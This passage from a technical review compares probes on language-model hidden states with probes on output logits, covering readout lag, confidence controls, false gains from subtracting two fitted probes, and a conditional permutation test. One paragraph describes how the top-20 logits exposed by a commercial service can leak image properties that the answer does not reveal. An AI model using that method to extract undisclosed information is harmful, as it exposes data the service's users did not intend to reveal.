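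The gap of 40 per cent may be too large, because the definition requires the probe to beat every external score and Gekhman and colleagues tried only three. The probe was also trained on 2,000 labelled questions, whereas the external scores were not trained. A classifier trained on the model's output probabilities would be a fairer comparison.

The 9 per cent figure does not depend on the choice of external score, because the comparison is with what the model wrote. But the probe receives a hidden state that the model computed after reading the proposed answer. Recognising the right name in a list is easier than recalling it, so the result shows a gap between recognition and recall. It doesn't show that the answer could be decoded from the hidden state before the model was given it.

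Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to pick one answer from the 1,000 samples, which gave a 12 per cent relative improvement in accuracy over choosing the most probable answer. They estimate that a further 40 per cent gain was unattainable because the model never sampled answers that the probe would have ranked first.

### What survives into the logits

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* compares probes on a model's hidden state with probes on its output logits. Each prompt assigned each of six entities a task from a pool of 25, then asked for one entity's task. The researchers trained one logistic probe on the last hidden state of Pythia-1.4B and another on the logits of the 25 candidate tasks. They used differently worded prompts for training, validation and testing. The table shows results at two points in the model's training, on test questions it answered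 wrongly. A positive difference in log loss would favour the hidden state.

| Training step | Wrong answers | Accuracy, hidden state | Accuracy, logits | Loss on logits minus loss on hidden state (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 232 | 0.047 | 0.026 | −1.811 (−2.053 to −1.564) |
| 143,000 | 193 | 0.140 | 0.181 | −0.007 (−0.179 to 0.162) |

The test found no advantage for the hidden state, but it had little chance of detecting one. Each probe had only 20 training examples per task, and neither clearly beat the 16.7 per cent accuracy expected from picking one of the six tasks in the prompt at random.

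Apart from sampling error, the large negative difference at step 1,000 must come from how well the two probes were fitted. The logits are a linear function of the hidden state, so every linear probe on the logits is also a linear probe on the hidden state, and the best probe on the hidden state must do at least as well as the best probe on the logits.

In another experiment from the same paper, six models tracked the value of a variable through Python programs. When a model predicted the wrong value, a probe recovered the right one 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as guessing among the values present would. But the probe did not beat the model's own logits for any of the six models. The right value was the model's second choice between 29 and 41 per cent of the time.

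In their experiment with questions about images, Fedzechkina and colleagues also varied how many of the model's output logits they gave a linear probe. The logits for "yes" and "no" are enough to determine the model's one-word answer. The researchers then added more of the highest logits and tested how much else about the image the probe could decode. $L$ is the number of layers in the model, between 33 and 41. The results below are for Qwen3-VL-8B on computer-generated scenes.

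| Input to the probe | Colour of the object | Size of the object | Type of noise | Average error in counting other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| Hidden state, best layer | 0.85 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 2 logits | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 1.78 |
| Logits of all spellings of "yes" and "no" | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 1.67 |
| $L$ logits | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 1.51 |
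| $2L$ logits | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 1.27 |
| $15L$ logits | 0.85 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| $15L$ logits, only the top 20 visible | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.55 |

With $15L$ logits, the probe does almost as well as with the best hidden state on the object the question is about, and somewhat worse on the rest of the scene. Results on photographs were similar. When the question was about something else, a probe on the hidden state predicted whether the photograph contained a person with 0.94 accuracy. A probe on two logits scored 0.50, which is chance, and one on $13L$ logits scored 0.92.

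Fedzechkina and colleagues write that even two logits predict the noise in an image with high accuracy. In the table, accuracy in predicting the type of noise rises only from 0.33 to 0.37, so their claim seems too strong for that model.

The low scores for two logits apply only to linear probes, because two real numbers can in principle identify any of the images.

The last row of the table simulates a commercial service that reveals only the 20 highest logits. The researchers set all the others to the lowest of those 20 values, and the probe still recovered several properties not mentioned in the question. Its accuracy levelled off at about 5,000 training queries, and it beat chance with only 100. A user without access to hidden states could therefore use the visible logits to learn things about an image that the one-word answer does not reveal.

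### Readout lag in training

A model's output also depends on how well it has learned to turn hidden states into logits. The unembedding matrix, or readout, does this. It has a row of weights $w_v$ for each token $v$, and the token's logit is $h\cdot w_v$, where $h$ is the hidden state. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether hidden states contain information before the readout can express it.

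Take the prompt "The keys to the cabinet". The model prefers "are" to "is" when

$$h\cdot(w_{\text{are}}-w_{\text{is}})>0.$$

A linear probe can use any direction in the hidden state to tell singular subjects from plural ones, but the model's choice between "is" and "are" depends only on the direction $w_{\text{are}}-w_{\text{is}}$. If the hidden states for singular and plural subjects differ only along directions orthogonal to this one, the probe can still detect the subject's number even though the model fails to produce the right verb.

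He and colleagues tracked the probe's accuracy and the model's own choices through the training of Pythia-6.9B. By step 512, less than 1 per cent of the way through, the probe was close to perfect on simple sentences of this kind, while the model's choices were at chance. Probes given only the prompt's tokens, or random numbers instead of hidden states, also stayed near chance. To check whether a better readout could have expressed the information, the researchers applied the readouts of other intermediate checkpoints to the same hidden states, but even the best of these was at chance.

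Comparing a probe with the model's own accuracy avoids the risk of a badly fitted baseline, which a comparison of two probes carries, because the model's accuracy requires no fitting. But a model that always prefers "is" also scores 50 per cent. Its preference could be weaker after plural subjects than after singular ones, as in the counterexample where the model always answers 0, and you could then tell the number of the subject from the difference between the two logits. Chance accuracy therefore does not show that the two logits lack the information. If the readout's columns are linearly independent, the full list of logits contains all the information in the hidden state.

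The loss on ordinary text, which depends on the probabilities of all tokens, gives more direct evidence for the lag. Applying the readout from step 1,000 to Pythia-1B's hidden states at step 256 gave a loss 1.50 nats lower than the model's own readout did. For the hidden states at step 512, the improvement was only 0.15 nats. The early hidden states therefore supported better predictions than the model's own readout produced from them.

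The final readout is a less reliable comparison. Applied to hidden states from step 1,000, it raised accuracy on subject-verb agreement from 0.800 to 0.925. When He and colleagues first rotated it to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible, accuracy dropped to 0.566, so the gain depends on how the two checkpoints' coordinates line up.

They then trained 31-million-parameter models that differed in the readout's learning rate. A slower readout produced a larger early gap between a probe's accuracy and the model's own at predicting how common the next token is. The gap closed by step 1,024 at the normal rate and at four times that rate, and by step 2,048 at a quarter of it. After 0.27 billion tokens, the model with the fastest readout had a loss 2.08 nats below that of the model with the slowest, but the final losses of all the runs were within 0.06 nats of each other.

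This experiment shows that the speed of the readout affects when information appears in the output. However, He and colleagues trained only one model per setting, and the readout made up 42 per cent of the parameters, compared with about 10 per cent in Pythia-1B. The effect could be weaker in larger models.

### Controlling for the model's confidence

Many probes aim to detect errors, but a model's own probabilities already give some indication of when it is likely to be wrong. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how much a probe adds to those probabilities. Carmichael computed the rank correlation between the score of a linear probe on a middle layer and the model's log loss on the actual next token in Wikipedia text, then recomputed it controlling for the model's highest token probability and the length of the hidden-state vector.

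The controls reduced the correlation for GPT-2 from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models from six families, they removed an average of 60.3 per cent of the correlation (range 43.8 to 75.8 per cent), so most of what the probes detected was available from the output.

The highest probability is a crude summary of the output. When Carmichael also controlled for the entropy of GPT-2's predictions, the correlation fell to 0.211. If a model's next-token probabilities were exactly right, the full list would determine the distribution of its loss, and no hidden state could improve a prediction of that loss. A correlation that remained after controlling for the full list would mean that the probabilities are wrong in ways a probe can predict.

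Carmichael approximates such a control by training a small nonlinear network to predict the loss from the last hidden state. The output-controlled residual is the correlation between the probe's score and the loss after controlling for confidence, vector length and this network's predictions. A positive residual means that the probe detects something the network missed, though a larger or better-trained network might still find it in the last layer. Carmichael varies the network's width from 64 to 512 units to check for this, which reduces the risk but cannot remove it.

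The probe can be useful either way. When it flagged 20 per cent of answers in question-answering tasks, it caught about one in eight of the confident errors that a monitor based on output probabilities missed.

### Subtracting two fitted probes

Subtracting the loss of a probe on the hidden state, $q_h$, from the loss of a probe on the logits, $q_s$, has the same flaw as the gain that Pimentel and colleagues estimated in 2020. The result also contains $D_s$ and $D_h$, the two probes' expected divergences from the true probabilities:

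$$L(q_s)-L(q_h)=I(Y;h\mid s)+D_s-D_h.$$

A poorly fitted probe on the logits raises the difference between the two probes' results, and a poorly fitted probe on the hidden state lowers it. The difference is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on how much more information the hidden state holds than the logits.

For example, suppose the hidden state holds no information about the target beyond what the logits hold. If the loss is 0.05 bits above the unavoidable minimum for the probe on the logits and 0.02 bits above it for the probe on the hidden state, the hidden state appears to add 0.03 bits. A larger test set would only measure this false gain more precisely.

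Giving the second probe both inputs, as in conditional V-information, does not solve the problem. Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, give an example in which the gain is false even with unlimited data and perfect training. Let $O$ be a model's output, equally likely to be $-1$, $0$ or $1$. Let the internal feature be $R=O^2$, and let the target $T$ be 1 with probability

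$$P(T=1\mid O)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-O^2}}.$$

This is 0.731 when $O$ is $-1$ or $1$, and 0.5 when $O$ is 0. $O$ determines $R$, so $I(T;R\mid O)=0$.

A logistic probe on $O$ alone has the logit $aO+b$. The target is equally likely to be 1 at $O=-1$ and at $O=1$, so tilting the probe in either direction cannot help on average. The best slope is zero, and the best constant prediction is the average probability:

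$$\frac{0.731+0.5+0.731}{3}=0.654.$$

The expected log loss of this prediction is 0.6449 nats. A logistic probe that also receives $R$ can use it as the logit and predict the exact probabilities, with a loss of 0.6192 nats. This lowers the loss by 0.0257 nats, although the second feature contains no new information.

Padding the first probe's input with zeros, as in conditional probing, doesn't help, because the padded probe still cannot compute the square of $O$. The feature also doesn't have to be an exact function of the output. When Liang and colleagues added independent noise, drawn uniformly between $-1$ and $1$, to $R$, a gain of 0.0105 nats remained.

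As in the earlier exclusive-or example, the gain is the correct conditional V-information for logistic probes. A class of probes that can compute squares would show no gain.

### An audit with no new information

Liang and colleagues constructed data with a known right answer to find out how often fitted probes show false gains in practice. They asked whether routing signals inside vision transformers, which classify images, help predict if a classification is correct. Routing signals record how a computation runs through the network, such as how much weight the outputs of earlier layers get or which of several subnetworks are used. These signals are not hidden states, but the comparison of probes works the same way for both.

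For each of six trained models, the researchers used 5,000 images to fit a logistic function that predicts correctness from the model's confidence. They then took 5,000 other images, kept the real outputs and routing signals, and replaced the correctness labels with random ones drawn using the function's probabilities. They call this an exact null because the new labels depend only on confidence, so routing cannot add any information about them beyond what confidence provides.

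Repeating the random draw 100 times per model gave 600 comparisons. In each, one probe received the confidence padded with zeros and the other received the confidence and the routing signals. A comparison counted as a gain if adding the routing signals improved both the log loss and the Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities), with 95 per cent intervals for both improvements entirely above zero.

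Logistic probes showed no gains. Probes with one hidden layer of 64 units showed gains in 308 of 600 comparisons, but none of these gains was evidence of new information. The rate ranged from 8 to 100 per cent across models. Across all four output summaries tested, the probes showed gains in 528 of 1,920 comparisons.

These results came from a default setting in the software library scikit-learn. When early stopping is switched on, its neural-network classifier sets aside a tenth of the training data and keeps the weights that have the highest accuracy on it. But the experiment scored probes by log loss, and a probe can reach its best accuracy long before its probabilities are good, because accuracy depends only on which label gets more than 50 per cent. The squared feature cannot explain the results, because the labels came from a logistic function of confidence, which is easy for the probe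 to learn.

Liang and colleagues confirmed this with 120 comparisons. They trained each probe for 100 passes over the data and selected two checkpoints from the same run, one by accuracy and one by log loss.

| Probe and added feature | False gains, selected by accuracy | False gains, selected by log loss |
|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn, routing | 50 | 0 |
| PyTorch, routing | 83 | 0 |
| PyTorch, random noise | 80 | 0 |

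Selection by accuracy stopped the probe on confidence after an average of 18 passes, compared with 56 under selection by log loss. For the probe with routing signals, the averages were 37 and 42, so selection by accuracy left the probe on confidence much further from its best fit. The loss of the probe on confidence exceeded that of the true label probabilities by 0.0264 nats under selection by accuracy, but by only 0.0007 nats under selection by log loss. This excess is the divergence $D_s$ from the formula for two fitted probes. Experimenters usually cannot observe it, but here the researchers knew the true probabilities because they had made the labels themselves.

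Selecting by log loss removed all 528 false gains in the full set of comparisons. A common control, in which the probe receives routing signals from other images chosen at random, was much less effective. With selection by accuracy, real routing signals still appeared to beat the shuffled ones in 308 of the 1,920 comparisons. Shuffling breaks routing's link to the output as well as its link to the labels, so it does not isolate what routing adds.

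### The cost in sensitivity, and a permutation test

A comparison that never shows a false gain may also miss real ones. Liang and colleagues tested this by adding an artificial routing signal of known strength to two of their datasets, 20 times each. The repaired comparison detected a signal worth about 0.005 nats in none of the 40 trials, and one worth about 0.01 nats at most once in 20. The average measured gain was still negative at 0.005 nats, probably because fitting the extra inputs hurt performance more than the signal helped.

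Selecting by accuracy does not solve this problem. On one dataset, it showed a gain in 16 of 20 trials with the signal, but also in 11 of 20 trials without it.

The conditional permutation test did better. It first estimates the distribution of routing signals for each possible output, written $\hat q(R\mid O)$, on separate data. It then creates 79 artificial datasets by reassigning the real routing signals among the images. A permutation $\pi$ has a probability proportional to

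$$\prod_i \hat q(R_{\pi(i)}\mid O_i),$$

so images with similar outputs tend to exchange signals. This roughly preserves the relation between routing and output while removing any other connection with the labels. The experimenter trains a new probe on each artificial dataset and compares its gain $\Delta^{(b)}$ with the gain $\Delta$ on the real data:

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\Delta^{(b)}\ge\Delta\}}{80}.$$

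Liang and colleagues required $p$ to be at most 0.025 for both scores, so for each score at most one of the 79 artificial datasets could match the real gain.

A badly fitted baseline cannot cause a false result in this test, because the loss of the probe without routing contributes the same constant to all 80 gains and so does not affect their ranking. If $\hat q$ were the true distribution, the chance of a false positive would be at most 2.5 per cent, whichever rule the experimenter used to select checkpoints.

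The table compares the two methods at a signal of about 0.005 nats, for neural probes selected by log loss. The backbone is the type of vision transformer.

| Backbone and images | Repaired comparison, detected | Permutation test, detected | Permutation test, false positives without a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, CIFAR-10 | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DeiT, CIFAR-100 | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

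Logistic probes were much more sensitive. With them, the permutation test detected the same signal in 200 of 200 trials on one dataset and 191 of 200 on the other. It produced one false positive in 200 trials without a signal on the first dataset and four in 200 on the second.

In practice, the distribution $\hat q$ is only an estimate, so the guarantee no longer applies. The false-positive rate was still low on the data with redrawn labels, at 59 in 3,840 tests. But individual results were unstable. One of eight decisions changed when the researchers ran the permutation sampler for twice as long.

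On real correctness labels, with neural probes selected by accuracy, simple subtraction had shown gains from routing of up to 0.069 nats. The permutation test found repeated evidence in only 12 of 176 combinations of model family, probe and output summary, with average effects between 0.0012 and 0.0054 nats. All 12 involved one type of network, DeiT, and eight persisted when Liang and colleagues replaced $\hat q$ with two other estimates. The remaining evidence could reflect real information in the routing signals or an error that the estimates share.

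The same test would be harder to apply to hidden states, because the experimenter would have to estimate the joint distribution of thousands of numbers given the logits, whereas the routing summaries contained between 8 and 23. Redrawing the labels is much easier. An experimenter can fit a function from the logits to the target, draw new labels from it, and count how often a probe with access to the hidden state still appears to outperform one that sees only the logits.
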